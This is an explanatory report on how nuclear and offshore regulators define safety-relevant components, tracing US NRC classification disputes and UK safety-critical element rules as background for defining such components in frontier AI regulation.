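# Defining safety-relevant components in regulation: binding definitions and guidance in high-hazard industries and frontier AI

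## What a regulatory definition of a safety-relevant component does

A nuclear power plant, an oil platform or an airliner contains many parts, but only some of them matter much for safety. Regulators of dangerous technologies therefore write a definition to identify those parts. Engineers check each item against it, and the items that fit get extra testing, paperwork and inspection. Everything else gets the care that a competent commercial buyer would give it anyway. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its guide *Safety Classification of Structures Systems and Components in Nuclear Power Plants*, dates the need for such classification to the early days of reactor design.

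A regulator can put the definition into binding law, publish it as guidance, or leave the operator to decide which items matter. Lawmakers now face that choice for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models and the companies that develop them. A definition would identify which of a developer's components, systems and functions deserve extra care, and whoever writes one must also decide what it should look like. Nuclear, offshore, chemical, aviation and product-safety regulators have been working on similar questions since 1970.

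### Why regulators sort parts at all

Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear power, where each item classified is called a structure, system or component (SSC). A containment building is a structure, the pumps and pipes that cool the reactor form a system, and a single valve is a component. Control software also counts as an SSC. A safety function is a task the plant must perform to prevent an accident or limit its harm, such as shutting down the reactor.

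The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposes "special treatment" on items placed in a high class, meaning requirements beyond normal industrial practice. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), a rule with a long explanatory preamble, gives examples such as particular examination techniques, testing strategies, documentation, staff qualifications and independent oversight. The NRC explains that much of this evidence is indirect because nobody can stage a major pipe break in a working reactor to test whether a valve survives it. The regulator therefore asks how the manufacturer made the valve and who checked the work.

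Indirect evidence is expensive. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for §50.69*, the cost study behind that rule, gives an example from the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant that needed a pair of flow guides for a valve. The nuclear-qualified pair cost $34,000, while identical commercial ones cost $842. An operator that paid the qualified price for every part would struggle to finish a plant, and engineers and inspectors also have a limited number of hours. The NRC said in 2004 that it wanted to let operators and its own staff concentrate on the structures, systems and components (SSCs) that contribute significantly to safety. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA calls the general idea a graded approach, meaning that controls should be as strict as the likelihood and consequences of losing control warrant.

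### The four choices inside a definition

Anyone who defines a safety-relevant component decides, knowingly or not, what criterion an item must meet, what kinds of things can be items, who classifies them, and what happens to those that qualify.

A functional definition classifies an item by what it does or what its failure would cause. The US definition of "safety-related", in *§ 50.2 Definitions* of the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), is functional. It covers structures, systems and components that a plant relies on to keep working during and after design-basis events, for any of three purposes: keeping the reactor's coolant boundary intact, shutting the reactor down and keeping it shut down, or preventing and limiting accidents that could expose people off the site to radiation. Design-basis events are the accidents and disturbances that designers have to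 assume and the plant has to withstand. People choose these events, and the definition doesn't cover items needed only for events they leave out. The NRC gives the example of a ruptured reactor vessel, which it left out as too improbable.

An enumerated definition names kinds of equipment. The same section of US regulations defines the "reactor coolant pressure boundary" this way, as pressure-containing components such as vessels, piping, pumps and valves, out to certain isolation valves and including the safety and relief valves. An engineer can usually tell from a drawing of the plant whether a component is included. The functional definition of "safety-related" depends partly on this list, because the first purpose it names is the integrity of the reactor coolant pressure boundary.

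Functional definitions based on the consequences of failure cover more components. The IAEA's definition of an "item important to safety", which Baroni and colleagues (2022) quote, includes any item whose malfunction or failure could lead to radiation exposure of staff or the public. This can include equipment with no protective function, such as a crane that might drop its load on a cooling pipe. Because the word "could" sets no limit, almost anything in a plant might qualify through a long enough chain of causes, and someone has to decide where the chain stops.

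A regulator can limit which components count as safety-relevant by setting a numerical threshold for how much each contributes to the risk of an accident. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that estimates how often combinations of failures lead to an accident. Analysts start with the frequency of an initiating event, then estimate the chance that the systems meant to cope with it fail. In an invented example, an initiating event happens once in 100 years, and two backup pumps each fail one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the accident happens about once in a million years (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year). If a shared cause, such as a bad batch of bearings, also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the accident becomes about eleven times as frequent, and the shared cause accounts for most of the risk. The weakness of classifying components this way is that the model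 includes only the failures the analysts thought of.

US operators may already choose to classify components partly by measured risk under a 2004 rule, *§ 50.69 Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* (eCFR), which was still in force in July 2026. Probabilistic risk assessment is central to safety classification under Part 53, the NRC's newest optional licensing route, but largely complementary under the older rules (Campbell, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). How long the older rules will stand is uncertain, because the NRC (2026) proposed a sweeping rewrite of its reactor licensing rules in July. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists February 2027 as the date for the final version.

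Regulatory definitions can cover more than physical parts, even though the word "component" suggests a physical object. The IAEA counts software faults, operator errors and maintenance errors among the causes of failure, and it has a separate term, "important human task", for a task that can improve or harm safety. In the US, the eCFR definition of a "basic component" includes the safety-related design, analysis, testing and consulting services that go with the hardware, whoever supplies them. A consultant's incorrect calculation can therefore count as a defect if it could create a substantial safety hazard.

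When a regulation lists the safety-relevant components, the regulator has mostly classified them in advance. A functional criterion tends to leave that work to the operator, so it matters what the regulator checks. Under the NRC's 2004 rule, the plant convenes a panel to classify components. The NRC assumed that the panel would have five members and spend an average of three days on each system, with three colleagues presenting the evidence. The NRC approves the panel's process beforehand, including the risk model, and inspects later, but the operator does not send it the list of items and their classes.

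The NRC had first planned something close to the opposite, with criteria so detailed and objective that a plant could apply them without prior approval. Commenters, mostly from industry, objected that detailed requirements had already produced numerous exemption requests in the past, and that the NRC would have to look at the risk models in any case. The agency gave way, partly because the rule was voluntary and operators had made clear that they would not use the detailed version. (Economists discuss the underlying trade-off, precision in the text against judgement in its application, as one between rules and standards.)

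The NRC's staff considered defining a new term, "safety-significant", and attaching special treatment to it. Items no longer covered would then have had no requirement to protect their design function, so the staff would have needed a second set of rules for them. Extending the meaning of an existing term looked easier, since the regulations already used it, but the staff would have had to reread every regulation containing the term to make sure that nothing else changed by accident.

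A regulator can also impose requirements beyond those attached to a component's class. The NRC (1984) wrote to every US power-reactor licensee that its jurisdiction over a safety matter does not depend on such classification terms. It accepted normal industry practice for most equipment that was important to safety but outside the strictest class. It had required more where it saw a need, and it intended to continue doing so. A definition of this sort therefore sets the default treatment, but it is not a complete statement of what the regulator may require of an operator.

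### Binding law, guidance, and the price of departing from each

The legal force of the same definition can vary greatly depending on where it appears. A binding definition appears in a statute, a regulation or a licence condition, and a regulator can take enforcement action if it is breached. Guidance describes a way to comply, and an operator may use a different one if it can justify it.

Statutes rarely address individual components such as valves. Legislatures tend to leave such detail to a minister or an agency. Section 15 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets the Secretary of State make health and safety regulations, and the US Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC change what counts as a production or utilization facility, the legal category that includes reactors. An operator who objects to the statute itself has to persuade the legislature or win in court.

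A regulation binds everyone it covers, and an operator who wants to depart from it needs an exemption. In July 1999, South Texas applied for exemptions from a range of special treatment rules for items it had judged to be of little importance to safety. The NRC approved them in August 2001. A licence condition binds one plant, and changing it takes a licence amendment. The NRC expected its staff to spend 400 hours on each application for the amendments that operators would need under the 2004 rule, on top of the operator's own work. Some exemption and amendment requests now take less work. The National Law Review reports in *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* that since April 29, 2026, many of them no longer need an environmental assessment, including requests for exemptions from quality assurance requirements.

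Operators can depart from guidance without formal penalty. The NRC states in its regulatory guides that "compliance with them is not required", and it accepts other methods if they support the findings that a licence requires. An operator who chooses another method has to show that it supports those findings, while one who follows the guide uses a method the staff have already accepted, which the NRC says "simplifies the approval process". Departing from the guide therefore means more review time and some risk of refusal, which may be enough to make the guide feel compulsory to a company with an idle plant.

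Britain's Approved Codes of Practice fall between binding rules and ordinary guidance. The workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, or HSE (2024), issues both the codes and ordinary guidance, and says that following the guidance is not compulsory unless it specifically states otherwise. Operators may also comply with the law without following a code. But if an operator is on trial for a breach of safety law and prosecutors prove that it did not follow the relevant part of a code, the burden of proof shifts to the operator. The court will find it at fault unless it shows that it complied in some other way.

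Engineering societies write technical standards, which become legally binding only when a regulator or legislature adopts them. Adoption is routine. For example, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance expects the NRC to issue a final rule in January 2027 approving the 2023 edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler and pressure vessel code. A document called a guide can also become binding. The NRC's *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers' Code Cases* (2014) incorporated three of the agency's own regulatory guides into its regulations by reference.

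### Two ways to draw the line wrong

A definition can leave out an item that matters for safety or include one that doesn't. For example, a definition might cover the relief valve on a reactor's coolant system, which opens when the pressure gets too high and should close again afterwards, but leave out the valve's position indicator, a light in the control room that shows whether the valve is open. It might also include the lighting in the plant's offices.

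The valve is easy to classify because the US definition of the coolant boundary names relief valves, and the office lighting is also easy. The indicator is harder. The enumerated definition doesn't cover it because it holds no pressure. It counts as "safety-related" only if the accident analysis relies on operators reading it, which isn't necessary if the analysis assumes that the valve closes by itself. A test based on the consequences of failure could include it, because if the valve sticks open while the light shows it shut, the operators may reasonably do the wrong thing while the reactor loses coolant. A PRA would capture this only if the analysts had modelled a misled operator.

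If the definition leaves out the indicator, the plant buys an ordinary one, tests it in ordinary ways, and may run for decades without trouble, so the omission is hard to find before an accident. Including too much is visible immediately in the plant's invoices. It also reduces safety in a way the invoices don't show, because inspectors spend time checking the qualification papers of an office lamp when they could be checking a valve.

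Quoted prices can overstate how much a safety-related label adds to the cost of a part. At Surry, a nuclear plant in Virginia, a small relief valve cost $11,000 as a safety-related item and $3,600 as an ordinary one. The plant's owner supplied those prices while the NRC was preparing a rule that would save operators money, and the NRC had few other prices to compare them with because it had received little of the cost data it asked for. Surry usually bought commercial equipment and qualified it for safety use itself, which lowered the cost of the valve to $4,400. If it bought the valve that way, the label added about $800, rather than the $7,400 difference between the two quoted prices.

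## United States nuclear rules, 1970 to 1991: one term defined, one left open

The US definition of "safety-related" began in an earthquake rule. Under Appendix A to Part 100 of the federal nuclear regulations, which covers the geology of reactor sites, designers work out a Safe Shutdown Earthquake, the strongest shaking that certain structures, systems and components (SSCs) must survive in working order. Three criteria identify those SSCs, and the appeal judges quoted them in the NRC's *Decision* (1984) on the Shoreham plant on Long Island. They nearly match the three purposes in today's § 50.2: keeping the coolant boundary intact, shutting down the reactor safely, and preventing or limiting the effects of accidents that could expose people off the site to radiation. The seismic rule measured that exposure against the guideline doses in Part 100. Section 50.2 applies the criteria to design-basis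 events in general.

By 1980, NRC staff were using the earthquake criteria as a general safety class. They explained why in testimony released with *Transmittal of Documents Requested Under FOIA 82-145* (Thadani, 1982). They reasoned that equipment that has to work through the worst earthquake needs very high quality, so they called it "safety-grade", a term the regulations did not define. NRC Regulatory Guide 1.29 listed the equipment that had to survive the earthquake, and the staff treated this as the list of all safety-grade equipment. They therefore used a list that engineers had drawn up for one hazard to decide which parts of a plant got the strictest treatment against all hazards.

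"Important to safety" entered the regulations in February 1971, according to the NRC's *Determining Which Structures, Systems, Components and Functions Are Important to Safety* (2022), in which the agency refused a petition to define the term. It appears in Appendix A to Part 50, the General Design Criteria, which set the basic design requirements for reactors. There it means structures, systems and components that provide "reasonable assurance that the facility can be operated without ..." to public health and safety. This is a goal for the whole plant, which no single component can achieve alone. An engineer can check whether a pipe holds reactor coolant, but the General Design Criteria contain no test of whether the pipe contributes enough to that goal to qualify.

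### Two quality assurance duties

The choice between the terms mattered because each carried its own quality assurance duty. Harold Denton, who ran the agency's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, explained the division in a letter to the utilities' lawyer (NRC, 1983). For safety-related SSCs, operators had to meet the 18 criteria in Appendix B to Part 50, which cover areas including design control, purchasing, inspection, testing, corrective action, records and audits. For SSCs important to safety, General Design Criterion 1 required quality standards and a quality assurance programme "commensurate with the importance of the safety functions to be performed". Operators could rely on generally recognised codes where those were good enough.

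A component's class affected its engineering standards as well as its paperwork. *FOIA 82-145* (Wilson, 1982) is a memo forwarding a freedom of information request, and the staff papers filed with it compare the engineering standards for safety-grade equipment with those for equipment that was only important to safety.

| | Safety-grade | Important to safety, but not safety-grade |
|---|---|---|
| Code for pressure equipment | Nuclear code, e.g. for emergency core cooling | Ordinary pressure vessel and piping codes, e.g. for the radioactive waste system |
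| Redundancy | Must still work after any single failure | No such requirement, e.g. for reactor control |
| Earthquake design | Seismic Category I, e.g. for the containment building | A lower category, e.g. for condensate and feedwater |
| Power source | Critical, nuclear-qualified supply | Ordinary supply |
| Quality assurance | Appendix B | A graded programme, still to come |

The graded programme still did not exist ten years after General Design Criterion 1 took effect. Major (1981) recorded in *Proposed Summary of the February 3, 1981 Subcommittee on Plant Features Important* that the staff had not developed detailed requirements for it.

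### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater after a problem in the equipment that purifies water returning from the turbine. A relief valve on the reactor coolant system opened as designed but then stuck open. The control-room indicator showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling while the reactor was losing coolant, and much of the core melted.

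An NRC task force found that equipment outside the safety-related class had affected the accident in two ways. The purification trouble started it, and the operators later kept the core cool with the steam generators and the reactor coolant pumps, a use that the safety analysis had not covered. In a passage that Thadani released with the testimony, the task force wrote that the classification system did not adequately account for either effect.

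The relief valve is part of the coolant boundary, but in a draft answer in Wilson's file, NRC staff listed it among the non-safety components connected with core cooling. Both can be right if the staff classified the valve's body separately from its opening and closing. The NRC did split systems this way elsewhere. At Shoreham, for example, only the section of the reactor water cleanup system inside the coolant boundary counted as safety-related. The staff also noted in the draft that after some small leaks, operators could open the relief valve to lower the pressure until emergency cooling starts automatically. A component outside the safety class could therefore help start equipment inside it.

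The position indicator is a clearer case. In February 1981 NRC staff met a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who advise the agency. According to Major, the staff named the indicator as an example of a component important to safety whose reliability had improved since the accident. The list of safety-grade equipment had not grown. This was the staff's view two years after the accident, and the plant's owner may have classified the indicator differently beforehand. The NRC found that the owner's quality assurance list had omitted several systems important to the plant's safety, and that other plants had the same gap.

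When the owner applied to restart Unit 1, the undamaged reactor next door, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that every system that could cause or aggravate an accident, or that operators might use to mitigate one, should meet all the safety-grade design criteria. NRC staff replied that such systems were already important to safety, but that only those needed for the three critical functions had to be safety-grade. They added that non-safety failures had damaged the core only in combination with operators' misuse of safety systems that were installed and available.

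The staff made a reasonable argument about the hardware, since making every feedwater part safety-grade would not have stopped the operators from turning down the emergency cooling. But the operators were acting partly on what the indicator showed, so their mistake depended partly on the unclassified equipment.

After the accident, the NRC drew up an Action Plan. Under item I.F.1, the agency would have written guidance for operators to extend their quality assurance lists to all equipment important to safety and to rank that equipment. The NRC estimated the cost for 40 plants still in design or construction. Each plant would need half a person-year to draw up the list, a quarter of a person-year annually for four years to meet the added requirements, and a tenth of a person-year annually for 40 years of operation. The total was 220 person-years, or $22 million at $100,000 per person-year,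 plus $250,000 for the NRC's own work. The staff could not calculate the benefit because nobody had measured how risk changed with the amount of quality assurance, but they gave the item a high priority.

The idea had little effect. The staff told the owners of five reactors, including Three Mile Island's Unit 1, to develop an expanded list. The NRC also put the idea into § 50.34(f)(3)(ii), a licensing regulation that requires the quality assurance list to include "all structures, systems, and components important to safety". Nobody had defined that class. The item was not among the Action Plan requirements that the commissioners approved in 1980, and the staff identified no need for the list in a 1983 guide to plant risk studies. The NRC eventually recorded the item as resolved with no new requirements, but the regulation's wording remained.

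### Denton's definitions and the utilities' objection

The Three Mile Island restart hearing also led the NRC staff to notice that they disagreed about what their own terms meant. The quality assurance branch called everything on a plant's list "safety-related", including radioactive waste and fire protection systems that met none of the three criteria. One section of the Standard Review Plan, the staff's manual for reviewing applications, classified "other systems important to safety" as a kind of safety-related system, which made "important to safety" the narrower term.

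The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, noticed that reversal while writing a safety analysis report for one of its plants. The extract in Wilson's file shows that it treated five phrases from the regulations, guides and industry standards as equivalent, including "safety-related" and "important to safety", and then wrote its own definition. An item was safety-related if it performed a primary or secondary function. Primary functions were the three in the seismic rules and support for them. Secondary functions included staying intact where an item's collapse could stop a primary function.

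On November 20, 1981, Denton tried to end the confusion with a memorandum to all his staff. He defined "important to safety" as the broad class of plant features that the General Design Criteria cover, "not necessarily explicitly", and that contribute in an important way to safe operation. He defined "safety-related" as the subset that meets the three criteria, with "safety-grade" as a synonym. He wrote that he wanted consistent language and did not intend to create new technical requirements or widen the staff's reviews.

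Denton's memorandum gave no criteria or examples for equipment that was important to safety but not safety-related. An undated set of definitions in the same file does give examples, such as the main feedwater system, the turbine, fire protection, emergency lighting and radioactive waste systems. Thomas Murley, who had proposed the definitions to Denton a month earlier, suggested that a list might be useful because staff kept raising the question. He also reported that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had criticised the scheme for lacking clarity and precision.

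Mr Bender, a committee member, had said at the February meeting that most equipment in a nuclear plant has some relationship to safety, so the useful question is what kind of relationship calls for special engineering. He suggested using "importance to safety" for the consequences of failure, "safety grade" for the quality an item needed, and "safety related" for the conditions in which it had to work. An item could then have ranked high on consequences without automatically needing the full set of safety-grade standards, but Denton kept the nested classes.

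The NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Appeal Board accepted the distinction on May 26, 1983, in ALAB-729, its Three Mile Island restart decision. It found nothing in the regulations to support the claim that the terms had to mean the same thing. The Utility Safety Classification Group, 39 electric companies that owned over half of the country's operating or planned commercial reactors, complained to the NRC that August. Denton replied in December. In January 1984 the agency sent the correspondence to every power-reactor licensee and applicant as Generic Letter 84-01.

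The Utility Safety Classification Group (1984) argued that the industry had used the terms as synonyms since the early 1970s and that NRC staff had not challenged this for almost a decade. It cited two sets of NRC regulations in which the staff had treated the terms as equal. It also quoted minutes from an internal NRC review committee, which had concluded in November 1983 that the blurred usage created "no clear and present safety problem". The group planned to petition the NRC to equate the terms formally and define both by the three criteria in the seismic rules.

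Good evidence supports the group's account of industry usage. The Tennessee Valley Authority had equated "safety-related" with "important to safety" in a formal safety document, and Denton conceded that the NRC's own usage had been inconsistent. But industry usage doesn't support the group's proposed definition. The Tennessee Valley Authority had broadened "safety-related" to include secondary functions, while the group wanted to narrow "important to safety" to the three criteria. Under the group's definition, General Design Criterion 1 would have covered only what Appendix B already covered.

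### Jurisdiction and open-ended duties

The Utility Safety Classification Group accepted Denton's point that the NRC's jurisdiction did not depend on either term. Its chairman, Bruce Harshe, wrote that the Atomic Energy Act let the NRC act immediately on any health or safety concern, however the equipment was labeled, and write regulations for less urgent ones. The NRC had already written such regulations for physical security and fire protection. The group feared a broad, undefined category through which the staff could regulate any item "regardless of its safety significance and without rulemaking". The group also expected inspectors to interpret the term inconsistently.

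The disagreement was therefore about whether an operator with no quality programme for a pump, for example, was already breaking the law. Everyone accepted that the NRC could order the operator to improve the pump in future. But if "important to safety" had no boundary, an operator could not be sure of complying with General Design Criterion 1, and an inspector could decide years after the purchase that the pump had always been covered. The staff were right about jurisdiction, but that did not remove this uncertainty.

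Denton thought the two sides differed mainly on whether standards for equipment outside the safety-related class were compulsory. The utilities had told the NRC that they already applied suitable standards to this equipment, and he mostly accepted this. But he believed General Design Criterion 1 required those standards, while the utilities regarded them as voluntary. An operator short of money can drop a voluntary practice without breaking any rule, so the staff had reason to resist the utilities' definition.

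The staff's position was weaker in practice than on paper, however, because for over a decade the NRC did not systematically check whether operators met the binding requirement. In Generic Letter 84-01, it admitted that its licensing reviews had not been specifically directed at whether operators' quality programmes adequately covered everything important to safety. The utilities' fears of constant intrusion therefore seem overstated for those years, though the NRC could have made them real by changing its policy, without any change to the text.

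### Shoreham

Both arguments came up in the licensing of the Shoreham plant. Its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), sorted everything in the plant into "safety-related" and "nonsafety-related". Suffolk County, which opposed the plant, argued that LILCO had to recognise a third group, equipment that was important to safety without being safety-related, and give it a written quality assurance programme. In September 1983 the Licensing Board agreed with the county about the term but found that LILCO's equipment had adequate quality assurance. It still added a licence condition requiring LILCO to "adopt and implement" the broader definition. LILCO appealed against the condition, and the county appealed against the finding on quality assurance.

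The Appeal Board thought the regulations and past practice varied too much for it to settle the meaning itself. In April 1984 it asked the NRC's five commissioners whether the terms meant the same thing for quality assurance purposes. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1984), issued on June 5, the commissioners declined to give a final answer. They accepted the board's finding that the history of the terms was "tortuous and somewhat inconsistent" and ordered a rulemaking, partly so that the agency could draw on the "institutional memories of as many individuals as possible".

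Until there was a rule, the licensing boards were to follow ALAB-729 and treat "important to safety" as a larger class than "safety-related." This rejected the utilities' argument that the two terms were synonyms. But the commissioners added that no rule had determined which equipment outside the safety-related class was important to safety. A piece of equipment outside that class would count only after a "particularized showing of clearly identified safety concerns" about that equipment, and any quality requirements had to fit those concerns. These limits gave the utilities considerable protection against open-ended duties.

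The Appeal Board applied the order in October 1984 in ALAB-788, a decision that reviewed six Shoreham systems the county said LILCO had misclassified. The classification of the standby liquid control system depended on which events counted as design-basis events. The system injects a boron solution to shut the reactor down if too few control rods go in. The board held that it did not have to be safety-related, because the plant would need it only for a kind of event that was not a design-basis accident. LILCO had nonetheless applied safety-related standards to the equipment essential for injecting the boron, and lower standards to the tank heaters. The board accepted this, noting that an alarm would sound if the solution got too cold.

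The turbine bypass system, which sends steam straight to the condenser when the turbine stops suddenly, was not safety-related either. Even if it failed together with the feedwater controller and the trip that responds to high water in the reactor, the judges expected only minor damage to a few fuel rods. They still attributed some importance to the system, so they checked its quality assurance and testing. Its steam lines met Appendix B, General Electric had applied its own quality programme to the valves, and LILCO had proposed periodic tests. The judges found these measures commensurate with the system's function and reached similar conclusions about the other systems.

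The county wanted LILCO to identify all its important-to-safety equipment and write procedures for it like those in Appendix B. The board rejected this because General Design Criterion 1 contains no such requirement. The county's lawyer had acknowledged that one list for all plants would be hard to write. The board also cancelled the licence condition as no longer necessary, so LILCO's mistake about the definition had almost no effect on what it had to do.

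The board's method worked reasonably well for the systems it examined, because the parties had named them and brought expert witnesses. It offered less protection against problems that nobody had noticed. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, someone would have had to show specifically why a small indicator light was a safety concern, and the people best able to do so worked for the plant's owner or its suppliers.

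### The rule that the NRC never made

On April 5, 1985, NRC staff sent the commissioners a proposed rule defining "important to safety" (SECY-85-119). The commissioners rejected it on December 31 and gave directions for another draft. According to the NRC, the commissioners concluded that operators did not have to maintain a specific list of important-to-safety equipment. The staff submitted their next paper, SECY-86-164, on May 29, 1986. It dropped the question of the list and included a revised definition and a review of how existing regulations used the term.

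By June 1987, three of the four sitting commissioners had voted on the new draft, two against and one in favour. The agency took no further action for four years. On June 24, 1991, Samuel Chilk, the Commission's secretary, recorded that the paper was closed because informal staff discussions had indicated that the commissioners might no longer need to address it. The NRC's 2022 account of these events does not give the wording of the two drafts or the reasons for the votes, so it does not show whether the two commissioners who voted against the draft objected to that particular definition or to having any definition at all.

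Over the years the NRC instead wrote separate rules for particular problems, including fires, a total loss of alternating-current power and the failure of a reactor to shut down when it should. This was close to what the utilities had asked for in 1984. Sometimes the agency specified which equipment a single rule covered. Its rule on whether electrical equipment can withstand accident conditions, § 50.49, covers safety-related equipment, other equipment whose failure could stop safety-related equipment from working, and certain instruments for monitoring an accident. General Design Criterion 1 stayed in force, so operators still had to have a quality assurance programme for a class of equipment that the NRC had not defined.

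## Offshore platforms and chemical plants since 1988: a functional definition and a list

Britain was already rewriting its safety law for oil platforms when the NRC gave up on defining "important to safety" in 1991. It was doing so because Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, had exploded and burned on July 6, 1988, killing 167 people. Maintenance workers had taken a relief valve off a pump that handled condensate, a light liquid fuel, and had closed the open pipe with a metal plate that was probably not leak-tight. The night shift didn't know the valve was missing and started the pump. The escaping condensate exploded, and the fire burst gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms. The crew had switched the platform's firefighting water pumps to manual starting because divers were in the water, and nobody could reach the pumps after the explosion.

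Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in his 1990 report, and the government accepted them all. Under the older rules, operators installed equipment that officials had specified in detail, and a company could comply without working out how its own platform might kill people. Cullen wanted regulations to set goals, such as protecting the crew from fire, and let the operator choose how to meet them. The operator would justify its choices in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the platform is safe enough to operate.

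Such an argument depends on equipment that can rust or seize up years after the regulator has read the argument, so somebody has to know which parts matter to it and keep checking them. In 1996, ministers added the term "safety-critical elements" for those parts to the offshore regulations.

### Two tests for a safety-critical element

The current definition is in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which cover the territorial sea around Great Britain and the British continental shelf. It applies to any part of an installation or its plant, "including computer programmes", if the part's failure "could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident" or if "a purpose" of the part is to prevent a major accident or limit its effect.

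This is a functional definition. Like the IAEA's, it contains the word "could", but the British drafters limited it in two ways. The chain of causes must end in a major accident, which the regulations define, and the item's contribution must be substantial, which they leave to judgement. Major accidents include fires, explosions, loss of well control and releases of dangerous substances, if they cause death or serious injury or have a significant potential to do so. They also include major structural damage with the same potential, certain diving accidents, and any other work accident that kills or seriously injures five or more people.

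The second test covers equipment that does more than one job. A ventilation system is mainly for comfort, but if its dampers also keep smoke out of the crew's shelter, that is "a purpose" too. The reference to computer programs makes the software that determines when to shut down a platform an element in its own right, which matters for AI developers because their safeguards are largely software.

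The relief valve and the firefighting pumps on Piper Alpha would have met the definition. The permit that should have warned the night shift falls outside it, because a permit is neither part of the installation nor plant. The 2015 regulations cover procedures separately, by requiring the operator to document a safety and environmental management system.

The US definition of "safety-related" depends on a set of design-basis events. The British definition doesn't, so an operator can't exclude a valve on the grounds that the relevant explosion isn't on a list. But the operator must still show in the safety case that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and a hazard that nobody imagined will be missing from the safety case and probably from the record of elements as well.

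In 2015 the definition was extended to cover environmental harm, following a European directive passed after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout. The official term became "safety and environmental-critical elements". Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* explains that operators must now assess the potential for a major environmental incident from the installation or within its 500-metre safety zone. The extension is narrower than the new name suggests, because an environmental incident counts only if it results from another kind of major accident, except those involving diving. On that wording, a large oil leak with no significant potential to hurt anyone would not be a major accident, and equipment whose only role was to prevent such a leak would not be a critical element.

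Ministers did not have to change either test when they later extended the regulations to platforms that store carbon dioxide or produce hydrogen. If the regulations had listed oil equipment instead, someone would have had to work out what a hydrogen platform has that an oil platform doesn't.

### From the definition to an independent check

The operator applies the definition first. It must record its safety-critical elements in writing and invite a verifier, an independent and competent person or firm, to comment on the record. For a production platform, it must do this before the design is complete, while changes can still be made on the drawings. The operator must also write down any reservations the verifier has about the record.

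The operator then sets up a verification scheme, which the verifier either draws up or is consulted on. The scheme must ensure that the elements are suitable and stay in good repair. The verifier examines the elements, tests them where appropriate, checks design documents, looks at work in progress, and reports its findings and any repairs it recommends. The operator must act on the reports and record what it did. The scheme continues for as long as the installation exists.

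Whether a valve is "suitable" depends on what the platform needs it to do, so operators write a performance standard for each element. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which has urged American regulators to adopt a similar system, describes a performance standard as a statement of what the element must do to prevent or mitigate a major accident. The standard should cover how the element functions, how often it is available, how reliable it is, whether it survives the accident, and how it interacts with other systems. In a hypothetical example, a shutdown valve must close within 30 seconds, fail no more than one test in 100, and still close after 15 minutes in a fire. A verifier can time how quickly the valve closes, but needs evidence about its design to judge whether it would close after a fire, because starting a fire on a working platform to test it would be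 unsafe.

Finally, the operator sends its safety case to the regulator, normally at least six months before operation begins, and may not operate until the regulator has accepted it. The safety case must include a statement about the operator's record of elements and their maintenance, which the operator makes after considering the verifier's reports and reservations.

The independence rules are fairly strict. Verifiers may not examine anything they are or have ever been responsible for, and they must be sufficiently independent of the management system that was responsible for it. But the operator sets the criteria for selecting its verifier, and the verifier has no veto over the record. A verifier who thinks the operator has left out a pump can object in writing, but must rely on the operator or the regulator to act. The objection still provides evidence, because an operator who overrode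 it will find it hard to claim after an accident that nobody had thought of the pump.

### What inspectors found between 2004 and 2007

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, examined the maintenance of offshore equipment in a three-year project called Key Programme 3. Offshore's *Operators rebuked over safety procedures* (2007) reports that the project involved targeted inspections of nearly 100 installations, including fixed and floating platforms, offloading vessels and mobile drilling rigs.

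HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* describes the method. Teams of three, usually two specialists from different disciplines and a regulatory inspector, asked operators a standard set of questions, some onshore and some offshore. They scored each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or an incomplete system, and green for compliance. They used white where they had not tested something or had no evidence. A committee later gave each platform one overall colour per topic. The teams also scored the condition of the plant and the results of tests on individual safety-critical elements, such as emergency shutdown valves and ventilation dampers.

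According to SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009), the physical state of the plant was "poor" at more than half of the sites, and inspectors found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 13 years of work for one person. Izundu's *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure* (2007) reported that HSE called some of the backlogs unacceptable and attributed various safety incidents to poor upkeep. HSE warned companies that they would face closure or prosecution if standards did not improve.

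These numbers cover more than the safety-critical elements. Corroded walkways and handrails also make a platform's condition "poor", and the 26,000 hours may include plenty of work on equipment that nobody had classified. HSE also targeted its inspections, so the share of platforms in poor condition may have been lower across the whole industry. Still, a better definition would not have fixed the management problems HSE found. The law had required operators to keep these elements in good repair for most of a decade, with verifiers to check, yet many senior managers were giving too little priority to maintenance and making too little use of their data on the condition of their equipment.

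In another finding that bears directly on the definition, Taf Powell, writing for the International Regulators Forum, reported that people across the industry poorly understood how degraded systems outside the safety-critical class could affect the control of a major accident. Occupational Health & Safety's *Three-Year Probe of UK Offshore Industry Finds Problems* (2007) quotes the accompanying warning that degraded utility systems and other unclassified plant could seriously impair the safety-critical plant in a major accident.

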